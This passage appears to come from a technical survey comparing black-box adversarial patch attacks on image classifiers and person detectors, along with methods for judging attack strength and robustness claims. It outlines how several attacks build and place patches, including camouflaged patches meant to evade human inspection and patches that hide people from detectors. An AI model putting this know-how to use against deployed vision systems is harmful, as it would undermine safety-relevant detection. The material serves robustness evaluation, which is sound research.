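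Suppose the smallest rectangle covers rows 40 to 150 and columns 50 to 160, which is 24.1% of the image. The first of the two others covers rows 60 to 190 and columns 55 to 165, and the second covers rows 50 to 195 and columns 52 to 170. Subtracting the second from the first gives +10 and −5 for the rows and +3 and −5 for the columns. Adding these differences to the smallest rectangle gives a new one that covers rows 50 to 145 and columns 53 to 155, or 19.3% of the image. The steps are large at the start because the ten rectangles differ a great deal, and they shrink as the rectangles grow more alike.

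Chen and colleagues tested DevoPatch on 1,000 photographs with ResNet-152, allowing 10,000 queries per image for untargeted attacks and 50,000 for targeted ones. They ran the score-based attacks on substitute scores made from the label. The first row of the table is an older random search that uses plain rectangles. Adv-watermark searches for the best place to put a logo.

| Attack | Success, untargeted | Area | Queries | Success, targeted | Area | Queries |
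|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rectangles, random search | 98.8% | 28.5% | 10,000 | 0% | – | 50,000 |
| MPA | 99.5% | 14.1% | 10,000 | 1.8% | 35.9% | 50,000 |
| TPA | 84.8% | 10.1% | 2,768 | 82.0% | 24.1% | 12,614 |
| Adv-watermark | 44.7% | 10.1% | 5,913 | – | – | – |
| Patch-RS | 55.4% | 10.1% | 4,754 | 0.1% | 24.1% | 49,950 |
| DevoPatch | 100% | 10.0% | 1,350 | 100% | 23.8% | 1,262 |

DevoPatch's 100% success rate is guaranteed, because the method starts with rectangles that fool the model and only replaces them with others that do. Its patch area is more informative, but isn't directly comparable with the other rows. TPA, Adv-watermark and Patch-RS were tested at a fixed area, while DevoPatch's 10.0% is an average over images that may have needed much more or much less. A fair comparison would count the images on which DevoPatch got down to the same fixed area, but the paper doesn't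 give that number.

The query counts also measure different things. For DevoPatch, Chen and colleagues counted queries until the patch reached its smallest size, but an attacker can't recognise that point and would normally keep querying. The Patch-RS figures are consistent with counting queries until the first success and counting each failure as the full 10,000. If so, its successful attacks took only about 530 queries each.

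TPA kept a targeted success rate of 82.0% without real scores. Its agent learns nothing before the first success, so this rate probably comes mostly from random draws from its dictionary of textures.

### How small the patch could be

The patch areas DevoPatch finds are upper limits on the smallest area that would fool the model. Chen and colleagues also tried multiplying the differences in step 2 by 4. With the same 10,000-query budget, this reduced the average untargeted area on ResNet-152 from 10.0% to 6.9%, but the search took 7,083 queries on average to reach its result, up from 1,350. With the original setting, the ten rectangles apparently become nearly identical early on, and most of the remaining queries achieve nothing. Chen and colleagues kept that setting because it looks more query-efficient, but multiplying by 4 is better for testing how robust a model is.

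Optimising the colours could make the patch much smaller. With real scores, Patch-RS fooled ResNet-50 on 79.5% of images using patches that covered 0.8% of the image. The models differ, but the gap roughly indicates what an attacker loses by cutting the patch's content out of a single photograph.

A tester can still use patch area to rank models by attacking all of them with the same settings. DevoPatch needed an average of 10.0% of the image for ResNet-152, 13.8% for the transformer ViT-B/16 and 14.8% for MLP-Mixer, a network without convolutions or attention.

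Targeted results raise a further doubt, because the patch is a piece of a real photograph of the target class. If nearly a quarter of the picture shows part of a real lionfish, "lionfish" is hardly a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues tested the patches made on ResNet-152 on two other models, which gave the target class on only 10.4% and 14.6% of images, so most patches didn't show the object plainly enough for every model to recognise it. But the search shrinks each patch until the attacked model is about to change its answer, so other models would often miss even a patch that clearly showed the object. Asking people what they see in the patched images would be a better test.

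### CamoPatch: circles that blend in

Williams and Li (2023), in *CamoPatch*, again use score access, and build a square patch from overlapping, semi-transparent circles, an idea they took from computer art. Seven numbers describe each circle: two for its centre, one for its radius, three for its colour and one for its transparency. A patch of 100 circles therefore takes 700 numbers to describe, whatever its size in pixels.

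A (1+1) evolution strategy, meaning one parent and one child, adjusts these numbers. In practice it is random search. Each step adds normally distributed noise to the numbers, queries the model and keeps the better of the two patches. Until a patch fools the model, the better patch is the one with the lower loss. Once both patches fool it, the better patch is the one that differs less from the part of the image underneath. The patch therefore gradually comes to look like its surroundings while still fooling the model.

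At regular intervals, the program tries a new position anywhere in the image. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes accepts a worse one, a technique called simulated annealing. If the new position raises the loss by d at iteration k, the probability of accepting it is

exp(−d·k/t)

where t is a constant that the tester chooses. With t = 1 and d = 0.1, the probability is 37% at iteration 10 and about 0.005% at iteration 100. As Williams and Li describe the rule, it could also exchange a successful position for an unsuccessful one, so anyone who reuses it should store the best successful patch separately.

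Someone who only wants to know whether a patch can fool the model doesn't need the camouflage and can stop at the first success. The further queries are useful for finding out how conspicuous a patch has to be, which would matter to an attacker who wants to get past a human inspector.

### IMPACT: several irregular patches at once

Patch-RS and CamoPatch optimise a patch's colours and position in turn. In *IMPACT*, Yang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) argue that an attack should choose the number, shapes, positions and colours of its patches together. Wei, Guo and colleagues had earlier reached a similar view in work on faces.

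Choosing everything together makes the search much larger, so IMPACT first compresses the patches into fewer numbers. Differential evolution then changes the mask and colours together, and an evolution strategy refines the colours afterwards. A separate procedure merges neighbouring regions into connected patches with irregular outlines, so that someone could cut them out and stick them on an object.

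IMPACT's extra freedom makes it slower. On ResNet-50, Gupta and colleagues measured 22.5 seconds per image for IMPACT and 0.8 seconds for Patch-RS on the same GPU. The difference may not matter to an attacker who pays for each query, but it will matter to someone testing many models on thousands of images.

### STROKE: adding thin bars, then replacing them

STROKE, the attack by Gupta and colleagues, goes back to a very plain search. It needs scores and scatters thin bars over the image. The bars all have the same length and width, and the program chooses only the centre, angle and colour of each. An untargeted attack works like this:

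1. Draw 25 random bars and query the model with each in turn. Keep the bar that leaves the correct class with the lowest score.
2. Repeat step 1 until the bars cover a set share of the image, such as 1%.
3. Take out one bar and leave the others in place. Try 25 random replacements, and keep the best if it lowers the score further. Otherwise put the old bar back.
4. Do the same with the next bar, and go round again after the last one.

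The attack stops as soon as the model gives a wrong answer. Step 1 chooses each bar without accounting for where later ones will go, so an early bar may be useless once the others are in place. Step 3 corrects this weakness, and TPA has no equivalent step.

Gupta and colleagues measured how much replacing bars improves on only adding them, using bars of 18×2 pixels on ResNet-50 and a limit of 10,000 queries. At 1% coverage, replacement raised the success rate from 64.0% to 84.6% of images. At 2%, where the attacker can add more bars, replacement helped less, raising the rate from 95.6% to 99.4%.

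However, part of this gain comes from extra queries. The version without replacement stops once it reaches the coverage threshold. At a 1% threshold, that takes about 14 bars per image, or 350 queries, if all images receive bars at the same rate. Even if harder images receive more bars, this version should stop within about 1,000 queries, whereas the full attack may use all 10,000. A better control would use the remaining queries to start again with new bars.

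STROKE applies its 1% limit to the average coverage over all the test images, including those it has already fooled, and not to each image. Suppose the model gives a wrong answer on half of the images once bars cover 0.4% of each. Those images receive no more bars, so the other half can reach 1.6% before the average rises to 1%. The hardest images can therefore end up with more than the stated coverage, which inflates the success rate. The result for one image also depends on which others are in the test. Anyone who reuses STROKE can avoid both problems by applying the limit to each image separately.

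The shape and colour of the bars mattered little. At 2% coverage on ResNet-50, circles succeeded on 96.8% of images and ellipses on about 95%, and on ViT-B/16 both did about as well as bars. Using only white bars lowered the success rate on ResNet-50 only from 98.4% to 95.2%, even though the program could then choose just their position and angle.

Scattered bars are not strictly an adversarial patch, because they don't stay within one region. Someone with a single sticker could not reproduce them, and a defence designed for one patch may not account for them. PatchGuard, for example, uses a network in which each feature depends on only a small part of the image, so one patch can corrupt only a few features. Bars spread over the whole image can corrupt many more. STROKE fooled a network with this defence on 55.2% of images, but that is little evidence of how well the defence handles the single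 patch it was built for.

Thin bars are also less effective when photographed. In a small trial, Gupta and colleagues photographed the altered images with a phone from 20 centimetres away, and the success rate fell from 99% to 46%.

### Search spaces that fit the budget

These attacks succeed with a few hundred or a few thousand queries because they choose each query from a fairly small set of possibilities. Some describe the whole pattern with few numbers, and others change only a small part of it at a time. The table compares four of these attacks.

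| Attack | Numbers in the whole pattern | What one query changes |
|---|---|---|
| DevoPatch | 4 | All four numbers |
| STROKE, 14 bars | 84 | One bar |
| CamoPatch, 100 circles | 702, with the position | The circles or the position |
| Patch-RS, 20×20 | 1,202, with the position | One coloured square or the position |

Patch-RS has the most numbers to set, but its query budget is large enough to set them. There are only a few hundred ways to paint one of its first large squares. In its last phase, when it changes one colour value at a time, it has at least 2,400 queries for repainting and only 1,200 values to try.

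A compact description of the patch helps any optimiser, so an attack that combines one with a swarm or an agent may succeed because of the description alone. Researchers can test this with little effort by running random search on the same description, with the same loss, number of starting candidates and query budget, and repeating both methods with several random seeds.

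## What success rates and query counts show when the methods are compared

Papers on patch attacks nearly all report a success rate and a number of queries, but they don't all count queries the same way. Suppose an attack fools the model on 80% of images after an average of 500 queries, and uses up its budget of 10,000 queries on each of the rest. The mean is 500 queries over the successes, but 0.8·500 + 0.2·10,000 = 2,400 over all the images. A paper could report either figure for the same runs.

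### How the main papers count queries

If a paper counts every failure as the full budget, a reader can convert one mean into the other:

mean over successes = [mean over all images − (1 − s)·B] / s

Here s is the success rate as a fraction and B is the budget. In the example, (2,400 − 0.2·10,000)/0.8 gives 500 again.

Averaging queries over successes alone makes an attack look faster if it fails on difficult images. Croce and colleagues compared Patch-RS with a variant that instead uses SignHunter to choose the patch's colours. On the classifier VGG, Patch-RS fooled 87.8% of images and the variant 82.6%. Patch-RS also averaged fewer queries over all images, 2,160 against 2,479. But the formula gives about 1,070 queries per success for Patch-RS and only 890 for the variant. Patch-RS probably looks slower on this measure because it also fooled some harder images, which took many queries.

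The mean number of queries over all images depends on the query limit, because each failed attack counts as the full limit. In one of the ResNet-50 tests that Gupta and colleagues report, IMPACT had a slightly lower mean than STROKE with a limit of 5,000 queries (676 against 700), but a higher one with a limit of 10,000 (1,044 against 796).

The median query count is less sensitive to failures than the mean, as long as the attack fools more than half of the images. If it fools fewer than half, the median is the query budget, or the number of queries a typical failed attack used.

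| Test | One counted query | Images in the average | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and colleagues, image-specific | One patched image | All | Full budget, unless the attack stops early |
| Croce and colleagues, universal | One patch tried on 30 images | – | Fixed budget |
| Gupta and colleagues | One patched image | All | Full budget |
| Wei, Guo and colleagues | One image sent to the hidden model | Successes only | Left out |
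| Chen and colleagues | One patched image, until the patch reaches its smallest size | All | None |

Some query counts are poor measures of how quickly an attack works. Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues list 10,000 queries for an older random search that places grey rectangles, because it always takes 10,000 samples and keeps the best. Their average of 983 queries for textured patches may include photographs that ResNet-50 already misclassified, counted as zero queries. If so, the average for the other photographs was about 1,350.

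Query counts usually leave out work done on surrogate models. Wei, Guo and colleagues compared their hybrid attack on face recognition with five others, and listed a dash instead of a query count for one that relies only on transfer. They conclude that choosing the patch's position and pattern together works better than alternating between them. However, the alternating attack had to estimate its gradients from queries, while their own could compute gradients on surrogates. The difference in results therefore doesn't show how much choosing the two together helped.

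### One patch on one image

The most informative comparison of different kinds of optimiser is still the one Croce and colleagues published in 2022. They attacked 500 ImageNet photographs with every method, using the same patch sizes and query limits. Untargeted attacks used a 20×20 patch and up to 10,000 queries per image, and targeted attacks used a 40×40 patch and up to 50,000 queries.

LOAP, the gradient attack that also moves its patch, was tested once with exact gradients and once with estimated ones. TPA is the reinforcement-learning attack that uses ready-made textures. Two variants of Patch-RS keep its position search but change colours using Square Attack or SignHunter. The table gives success rates, with the mean number of queries over all images in brackets.

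| Attack | VGG, untargeted | ResNet, untargeted | VGG, targeted | ResNet, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOAP, exact gradients | 98.3% | 82.2% | 99.4% | 94.8% |
| Patch-RS | 87.8% (2,160) | 79.5% (2,808) | 72.7% (22,912) | 55.6% (30,290) |
| Variant with Square Attack | 85.6% (2,367) | 78.5% (2,877) | 70.9% (23,749) | 53.7% (32,290) |
| Variant with SignHunter | 82.6% (2,479) | 75.3% (3,290) | 63.6% (25,634) | 48.6% (31,250) |
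| LOAP, estimated gradients | 55.1% (5,879) | 40.6% (6,870) | 23.9% (44,134) | 18.4% (45,370) |
| TPA | 46.1% (6,085) | 49.0% (5,722) | 5.1% (29,934) | 6.0% (31,690) |

Query counts are misleading without success rates. In the targeted test on ResNet, TPA and Patch-RS used almost the same mean number of queries, but Patch-RS succeeded nine times as often. TPA's mean is low because the method stops when its reward levels off, even if the attack has failed.

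Croce and colleagues repeated the randomised attacks with five seeds, and the success rates varied by about one percentage point. Patch-RS's lead over the Square Attack variant on ResNet is therefore too small to matter, but the gap between the three random searches and the other two score-based attacks is far larger than chance could explain. The baselines' settings were also reasonable, since Croce and colleagues tuned LOAP's estimated gradients for the highest success rate and got TPA's untargeted settings from its developers.

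Rankings can change with the part of the image the attack may alter. Croce and colleagues also tested frame attacks, which may recolour only a thin border around the image. With frames, the SignHunter variant beat the Square Attack variant on both models. In the targeted test on VGG, it succeeded on 52.0% of images, compared with 32.9% for the Square Attack variant. The Square Attack variant had done better in the same test with patches.

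### What it costs to lose the gradient

LOAP's success rate drops sharply when it has to estimate its gradients, partly because it uses its limited queries poorly. Patch-RS has the same access and query budget, so comparing the two shows how much of the drop a better search can recover. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

| | VGG, untargeted | ResNet, untargeted | VGG, targeted | ResNet, targeted |
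|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOAP's loss when it estimates gradients | 43.2 | 41.6 | 75.5 | 76.4 |
| Recovered by Patch-RS | 32.7 | 38.9 | 48.8 | 37.2 |
| Remaining gap | 10.5 | 2.7 | 26.7 | 39.2 |

In the untargeted tests, a better search recovers most of the success rate lost without exact gradients. In the targeted test on ResNet it recovers about half, so exact gradients appear to matter much more when the attacker needs a particular wrong answer. Random changes can fairly easily find a pattern that lowers the correct class's score because many patterns do so, but far fewer raise the score of one chosen class above 999 others.

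The estimated gradients were very rough. Each LOAP step used 11 queries, ten in five pairs to estimate the gradient and one to try a new position, which allows about 900 steps in 10,000 queries. Five random pairs give an estimate about 86 degrees from the true gradient for a 20×20 patch and about 88 degrees for a 40×40 patch. The attack added each new estimate to the previous ones, which cancels some of the error, but the older estimates were partly out of date because the patch had since changed.

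The remaining gap only approximates the advantage of exact gradients, because a better score-based attack might narrow it further and a stronger white-box attack would widen it. White-box LOAP took 1,000 steps and could move its patch only five pixels at a time, so it may have become stuck in poor positions. Its 82.2% success rate on ResNet is unlikely to be the highest possible with a 20×20 patch.

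The two versions of LOAP differed in their step sizes and the number of directions they tried, as well as in their gradients. The white-box version tried all four directions at each step, while the version with estimated gradients tried one, to save queries.

White-box attacks can lose to random search when the main difficulty is choosing which pixels to change. In another test by Croce and colleagues, the attacker could alter any 50 pixels of a photograph. ResNet-50 misclassified 95.8% of images after random search with 10,000 queries, compared with 81.2% after a version of PGD with exact gradients. Both figures include images the model misclassified before the attack. Gradients are much more useful for deciding how to change a pixel's colour than for deciding which pixels to change. With a square patch, the attacker has only one location to choose, which may be why white-box LOAP stayed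 ahead in all four patch tests.

### Why TPA fell from 99% to less than half

In the original tests by Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues, TPA fooled ResNet-50 on about 99.6% of correctly classified images. In the test by Croce and colleagues, it succeeded on 49.0%.

The main difference is the area the patches could cover. The original attack could cover up to 16% of a difficult image with eight 2% patches, whereas Croce and colleagues allowed one patch covering 0.8%. In the targeted tests, the original attack could use ten 4% patches, while Croce and colleagues allowed one 3.2% patch.

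TPA relies on adding patches to an image that earlier patches have already made harder to classify, so a limit of one patch ends the attack after the first agent. The agent also can't change the pixels within its patch, and a 20×20 crop shows only a small piece of a ready-made texture. Patch-RS can change every pixel in the patch, so it suits a small patch better.

Early stopping also hurt TPA's results in targeted attacks. Its settings allowed 50 updates of 1,000 queries each, or 50,000 queries in total. About 95% of these attacks failed, so the median query count, about 34,000 on both models, describes a typical failure. TPA therefore often stopped with nearly a third of its queries unused. Starting a new agent with the remaining queries might have raised its success rate, though probably not close to the 72.7% and 55.6% of Patch-RS.

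The choice of model doesn't explain the drop. Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues had not attacked VGG because they made their textures with VGG19, which might have given TPA an unfair advantage. In the later test, TPA did slightly worse on VGG than on ResNet.

Both results are useful, but for different questions. A tester can use the 99% figure to judge what an attacker could do with several stickers, but it shouldn't appear in a table beside results for attacks limited to one small patch.

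### One patch for every image

Universal patches are harder to find with scores alone. Croce and colleagues optimised 50×50 patches for ten target classes, then tested each on 500 images at 100 random positions. The score-based attacks could try up to 100,000 candidate patches, each on 30 images. The table gives the share of test placements that produced the target class. The first row shows results for white-box patches tested on the model used to make them, but on new images.

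| Attack | VGG | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, exact gradients | 99.6% | 94.9% |
| Patch-RS | 70.8% | 30.4% |
| Variant with Square Attack | 72.9% | 29.6% |
| Variant with SignHunter | 63.9% | 13.8% |
| ZO-AdaMM | 45.8% | 6.0% |
| PGD, estimated gradients | 35.1% | 15.5% |
| PGD, transferred from the other model | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| MI-FGSM, transferred from the other model | 1.3% | 0.0% |

Random search ranked first among the score-based methods on both models, but the order of the others changed. ZO-AdaMM and the variant with SignHunter both beat the simpler gradient-estimation attack on VGG but fell behind it on ResNet, though the SignHunter variant did so only slightly. Testing only on VGG would therefore have given a misleading ranking of these methods.

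On ResNet, the white-box attack's success rate is 64.5 percentage points higher than that of the best score-based attack, compared with a gap of 39.2 points for targeted image-specific patches. On VGG, the gap is 26.7 points in both tests. The white-box attack took 1,000 steps on 200 images, which required 200,000 forward passes and 200,000 backward passes. The score-based attacks needed 3 million forward passes, and the best of them succeeded only a third as often as the white-box attack on ResNet.

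The transferred patches worked very well on the models used to make them but failed almost completely on the attacked model. They needed no queries to that model. However, they came from a single surrogate with a different design, which makes transfer difficult. The result shows that a poor surrogate can make transfer useless, but it doesn't rule out successful attacks without queries.

Results for a single class can also vary greatly from run to run. Across three runs of Patch-RS on VGG, patches for "polecat" succeeded 47.1% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 32.3 percentage points. For "butcher shop", the average was 44.1% and the standard deviation was 31.1 points. If a universal attack fails once, the tester should repeat it before drawing any conclusion about the model.

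### What later tests found

The comparison now includes newer attacks and a transformer. In 2026, Gupta and colleagues published a table comparing STROKE, their attack with scattered bars, with three other attacks. They ran only STROKE themselves and took the other results from the 2025 paper on IMPACT by Yang, Zuo and colleagues. The figures below are for a nominal area of 1% and a limit of 10,000 queries, with mean queries in brackets for the untargeted attacks.

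| Attack | ResNet-50, untargeted | VGG16, untargeted | ViT-B/16, untargeted | ResNet-50, targeted | VGG16, targeted | ViT-B/16, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STROKE | 92.8% (1,469) | 100% (231) | 95.8% (1,106) | 31.8% | 71.8% | 69.6% |
| IMPACT | 90.0% (1,518) | 94.6% (1,310) | 88.4% (1,652) | 38.4% | 27.6% | 30.6% |
| Patch-RS | 88.2% (1,990) | 92.4% (1,562) | 86.2% (2,175) | 10.8% | 16.6% | 9.2% |
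| TPA | 51.0% (5,705) | 56.2% (5,204) | 48.4% (5,854) | 7.6% | 9.4% | 6.8% |

These figures confirm the older ranking of Patch-RS and TPA, and TPA's 51.0% on ResNet-50 is close to the 49.0% it had reached with a slightly smaller patch. Doubling the patch area to 2% raised TPA's result only to 57.0%, so TPA needs far more than 2% to approach its original result.

Gupta and colleagues also reran Patch-RS on ResNet-50 with the same patch area and query budget, and got a success rate of 83.3%, compared with 88.2% in the earlier results. On ViT-B/16, they got 82.1%, compared with 86.2%, and the mean number of queries rose from 2,175 to 3,589. They call their results broadly consistent with the earlier ones, which is fair for the success rates but less so for the query counts.

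If rerunning one attack can change its success rate by five points, smaller differences between results from different papers mean little, including STROKE's 2.8-point lead over IMPACT on ResNet-50. STROKE's leads of about 40 points in the targeted tests on VGG16 and ViT-B/16 are much too large to dismiss this way. IMPACT did better in the targeted test on ResNet-50, where its lead grew to nearly 15 points when the area was 2%.

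When the query limit on ResNet-50 rose from 5,000 to 10,000, IMPACT's mean query count rose by 282, from 1,236 to 1,518. But IMPACT still failed on 10% of the images. If each failure counted as the full budget, these images alone would have added 500 to the mean. Either the failures weren't counted that way, or the results for the two limits come from separate runs and the run with the higher limit happened to succeed sooner.

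Gupta and colleagues' reruns allow a better comparison of speed because they ran three attacks on ResNet-50 with the same images, graphics processor, batching and counting rule. The reruns used a nominal patch area of 2% and 10,000 queries. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the rows above them.

| | STROKE | IMPACT | Patch-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 98.4% | 95.8% | 92.4% |
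| Mean queries over all images | 796 | 839 | 1,557 |
| Seconds per image | 0.22 | 22.53 | 0.77 |
| Milliseconds per query | 0.28 | 26.9 | 0.49 |
| Seconds per image if each reply took 0.1 seconds | 80 | 106 | 156 |

STROKE and IMPACT used nearly the same number of queries, but IMPACT took about 100 times as long. All three attacks called the same model, so nearly all of IMPACT's extra time must come from computing its candidate patches. Testing 1,000 images would take about four minutes with STROKE, 13 minutes with Patch-RS and more than six hours with IMPACT.

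Against an online service, the time spent waiting for replies would matter more. If every reply took 0.1 seconds and the attacker sent one image at a time, IMPACT would be faster than Patch-RS. A report should therefore give both query counts and running time, because one can't be inferred from the other.

The areas in these reruns still don't match exactly, because STROKE's 2% is an average over the batch, while the other two attacks have a limit for each image. STROKE seems to find errors very quickly, but part of its advantage over Patch-RS may come from this looser limit and from scattering its bars, not from searching better.

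IMPACT overtook STROKE when the results were photographed. STROKE's success rate fell from 99% to 46% in a phone-camera trial, while IMPACT's fell from 85% to 52% under a similar procedure. Blur probably degrades STROKE's thin bars more than IMPACT's connected patches. A digital ranking is therefore a poor guide for someone who intends to print the patch.

Some tests are too easy to separate the methods. On the small CIFAR-10 images, IMPACT, Patch-RS and STROKE each caused an error on at least 97.8% of images using patches with a nominal area of 5%. The methods differed more in the targeted test on CIFAR-100, where IMPACT succeeded on 90.1% of images, Patch-RS on 82.5% and STROKE on 80.8%.

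### Hiding people from detectors

*Patch of Invisibility* (Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper, 2023) compared optimisers on five object detectors. Its own attack, BBNP, searches the latent space of BigGAN, an image generator. BBNP describes each patch with 120 numbers. It uses an evolution strategy much like NES to estimate a gradient from the detector's scores, then updates the numbers using that gradient. The patch is universal and covers a quarter of each person's bounding box.

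The table gives average precision for people, so a lower number means a stronger attack. Where Lapid and colleagues tried several settings, it gives the best result for each detector.

| Attack | Tiny-YOLOv3 | Tiny-YOLOv4 | YOLOv5s | SSD-L | L-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 72.4 | 95.4 |
| Random search, pixels | 79.6 | 79.6 | 73.6 | 67.4 | 88.7 |
| NES, pixels | 77.7 | 77.9 | 71.8 | 67.2 | 87.7 |
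| Random search, latent space | 68.2 | 67.1 | 53.5 | 61.9 | 87.0 |
| Square Attack | 43.9 | 61.6 | 61.7 | 62.8 | 86.3 |
| Sparse-RS | 41.6 | 47.1 | 63.0 | 64.0 | 82.2 |
| BBNP | 23.2 | 16.3 | 28.6 | 37.2 | 57.3 |
| White-box, latent space | 16.9 | 14.5 | 36.1 | 35.9 | 86.6 |
| White-box, pixels | 8.4 | 11.3 | 25.6 | 43.7 | 85.9 |

BBNP had an advantage in this table because Lapid and colleagues tried eight settings for it, compared with one each for Sparse-RS and Square Attack. But even BBNP's worst setting beat the best result of every other score-based attack on all five detectors, so choosing the best of eight doesn't explain its lead.

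Four of the rows help separate the effect of the optimiser from the effect of how the patch is described. On Tiny-YOLOv3, random search on pixels left a precision of 79.6. Replacing random search with NES lowered this by 1.9 points, and moving random search to the latent space lowered it by 11.4. Making both changes, as BBNP does, lowered it by 56.4. The number of values probably explains much of why NES helps more in the latent space. With 120 values, 110 random directions can give an estimate about 46 degrees from the true gradient. With the tens of thousands of values in the pixel version, the estimate would be at least 87 degrees away.

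This is a rare case in which a more complicated optimiser clearly beat random search when both used the same description of the patch. However, random search may have been poorly tuned, because Lapid and colleagues kept the size of its changes fixed, whereas Patch-RS shrinks them over time.

The results for Sparse-RS also suggest weak tuning. When Lapid and colleagues optimised a Sparse-RS patch on YOLOv5s and tried it on Tiny-YOLOv3, it reduced precision to 33.9, while a patch optimised directly on Tiny-YOLOv3 reduced it only to 41.6. The direct search had therefore missed a better patch. The same happened with Square Attack, where precision was 32.5 with the transferred patch and 43.9 with the direct one.

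BBNP beat only one of the two white-box attacks on each of YOLOv5s and SSD-L, although Lapid and colleagues say it did better than the white-box approaches on these models. It lost to the pixel attack on YOLOv5s and to the latent-space attack on SSD-L. On the transformer L-DETR, BBNP beat both by more than 28 points. A white-box attacker could also have run BBNP, so that result mainly shows that the two gradient attacks, used with their default settings, were badly suited to L-DETR.

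Every attack had a stated budget of 110,000 queries, which for BBNP means 1,000 rounds of 110 patches each. But the algorithm averages each patch's loss over the training photographs. If it used 100 photographs, a service that counted each image as a query would record 11 million queries.

### The missing swarm

None of these comparisons includes a particle swarm, and neither do the tests by Chen and colleagues or by Williams and Li. Williams and Li did compare their camouflaged patches with five other attacks, including Patch-RS, TPA and a score-based version of LOAP. There appears to be no published test that compares a swarm with either Patch-RS or a white-box patch attack using the same images, patch area and budget.

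The thermal-camera test by Hu and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison. It tests a particle swarm, differential evolution and random search using the same description of the pattern, but includes no gradient attack and none of the stronger random searches. The other swarm results come from lens strips, thermal blocks and whole-image noise, so readers can't compare them directly with the results in the tables above.

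A particle swarm would probably struggle to match Patch-RS on easier images. Patch-RS fooled VGG on half of the images within 429 queries, enough for a swarm of 30 particles to complete only 14 iterations. The full budget of 10,000 queries would allow 333 iterations, so the swarm might still do well on harder images.

A tester could settle this by running both methods under the same conditions on a 20×20 patch of 25 coloured blocks. Describing this patch takes 77 numbers, including those for its position.

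## Telling a robust model from a failed attack

When an attack fails on an image, either no patch of that size fools the model or the optimiser missed the ones that do. The model's accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper limit on its true robustness. A stronger attack gives a tighter limit, as Yatsura (2024) notes in *Towards Efficient Black-Box Robustness Evaluation and Certifying Robustness against Adversarial Patch Attacks*. A tester who reports that a model withstood most patches also has to show that the attack was good enough to find harmful ones.

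### Signs of a weak attack

| Fault | Sign |
|---|---|
| The gradients are blocked or uninformative | An attack without gradients fools images that the white-box attack can't |
| Too few steps | The success rate rises when the attack runs ten times as long |
| Only one starting point | Runs from other random colours fool different images |
| A fixed, badly chosen position | The same attack succeeds elsewhere in the image |
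| A saturated loss | The gradient is almost 0 on images the model still gets right, and another loss raises the success rate |
| Too small a query budget | The attack is still fooling new images when the queries run out |

Doubling the number of steps isn't a sufficient check, because the error rate of Rao and colleagues' patch-trained network rose sharply only after 100 steps.

A median query count can show that an attack's query budget was too small. In the targeted test on ResNet by Croce and colleagues, Patch-RS succeeded on 55.6% of images within 50,000 queries, with a median of 34,775. It had therefore fooled half of the images after about 35,000 queries, and the last 15,000 added another 5.6 percentage points, so a larger budget would probably have raised the success rate further. Plotting the success rate against the number of queries shows this more directly.

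### Blocked gradients

Many defences cause gradient masking, which makes harmful patches hard for the optimiser to find. For example, rounding every colour to one of eight levels makes the loss change in steps, so its gradient is 0 almost everywhere, although a larger change to the patch would still raise or lower the loss. A defence that blurs a random part of the image produces a different gradient each time it runs.

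To check for blocked gradients, a tester can compare the computed gradient with central differences for a few pixel values. If the loss clearly changes when a value moves by 10/255 but the computed gradient is 0, something is blocking the gradient. The tester can also enlarge the patch. If the attack still fails on many images when the patch covers nearly the whole picture, the attack must be faulty.

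To get past rounding, the tester can apply the real defence in the forward pass and compute the backward pass as if the defence had left the image unchanged. To get past a random defence, the tester can average the gradient over many draws, as in expectation over transformation.

A search that uses only scores or labels avoids the problem, but it can also be badly tuned. Yatsura trained a small controller to choose the size and colour of the changes in Square Attack, the random search for faint noise. The controller improved the estimate of robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 models by up to 5.6% over hand-designed schedules.

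### When random search beats exact gradients

Even with sound gradients, a white-box attack can do worse than random search, as it did in the 50-pixel test by Croce and colleagues. The table gives both models' error rates, which also count photographs they misclassified before the attack.

| Attack | Access | VGG | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | Scores | 98.2% | 95.8% |
| PGD₀ | Weights | 87.0% | 81.2% |
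| PGD₀, estimated gradients | Scores | 61.4% | 51.8% |
| JSMA-CE | Weights | 42.6% | 39.6% |

PGD₀ takes a gradient step on all the pixels, keeps the 50 that have changed most and resets the others. JSMA-CE changes the pixels with the largest gradients. Exact gradients helped PGD₀, which did 26 to 29 points worse when it had to estimate them. But a gradient describes the effect of changing each pixel slightly, whereas this attacker replaces some pixels completely and must leave the rest alone. If a useful pixel comes 51st in the ranking, PGD₀ resets it and loses that progress. Random search swaps whole pixels and measures the effect of the swap directly.

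The error rate also depends heavily on which white-box attack is used. In a second test, the attacker could change only 50 single colour values. Six white-box attacks on VGG, using the same photographs, produced error rates from 33.0% to 89.6%, while random search reached 92.8%. A model reported to have "withstood a white-box attack" may have faced only the weakest of the six.

A weak attack can also overstate the robustness of models trained to resist attacks. A CIFAR-10 network trained against noise kept 31.3% accuracy when PGD₀ changed 24 pixels, but only 14.3% when random search did.

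This problem is much smaller for a single square patch, and white-box LOAP still outperformed random search. There are about 10¹⁷⁰ ways to choose 50 pixels from 50,176, but only 42,025 positions for a 20×20 patch. Attacks with several patches or irregular outlines involve more discrete choices. Two 20×20 patches have nearly 900 million possible pairs of positions, so a tester might search for the positions at random and use gradients for the colours.

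### A defence against noise, tested with patches

Yang and colleagues attacked a ResNet-152 with feature denoising, a defence that filters the network's internal features and trains it on images with adversarial noise. Without an attack, the model's accuracy was 61.6%. Whole-image PGD noise, made with access to the weights, reduced accuracy to 55.7% after 10 steps and 45.5% after 100. TPA, the reinforcement-learning attack with ready-made textures, used only the model's output scores. It reduced accuracy to 1.6% in one setting, with patches covering an average of 4.7% of the image, and to 1.3% in another, with patches covering an average of 2.9%. It needed fewer than 1,000 queries on average.

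PGD and TPA differed in the kind of perturbation they made as well as in their optimiser. PGD could change every pixel slightly, while TPA could completely replace a small part of the image. The network had been trained to resist slight changes, but not large ones in a small area. These results therefore don't show that reinforcement learning is a better optimiser than gradient descent.

To separate them, Yang and colleagues would have had to run PGD on patches of the same size, which they didn't do on this network. They also don't say how strong the PGD noise could be or whether it had to produce a particular class.

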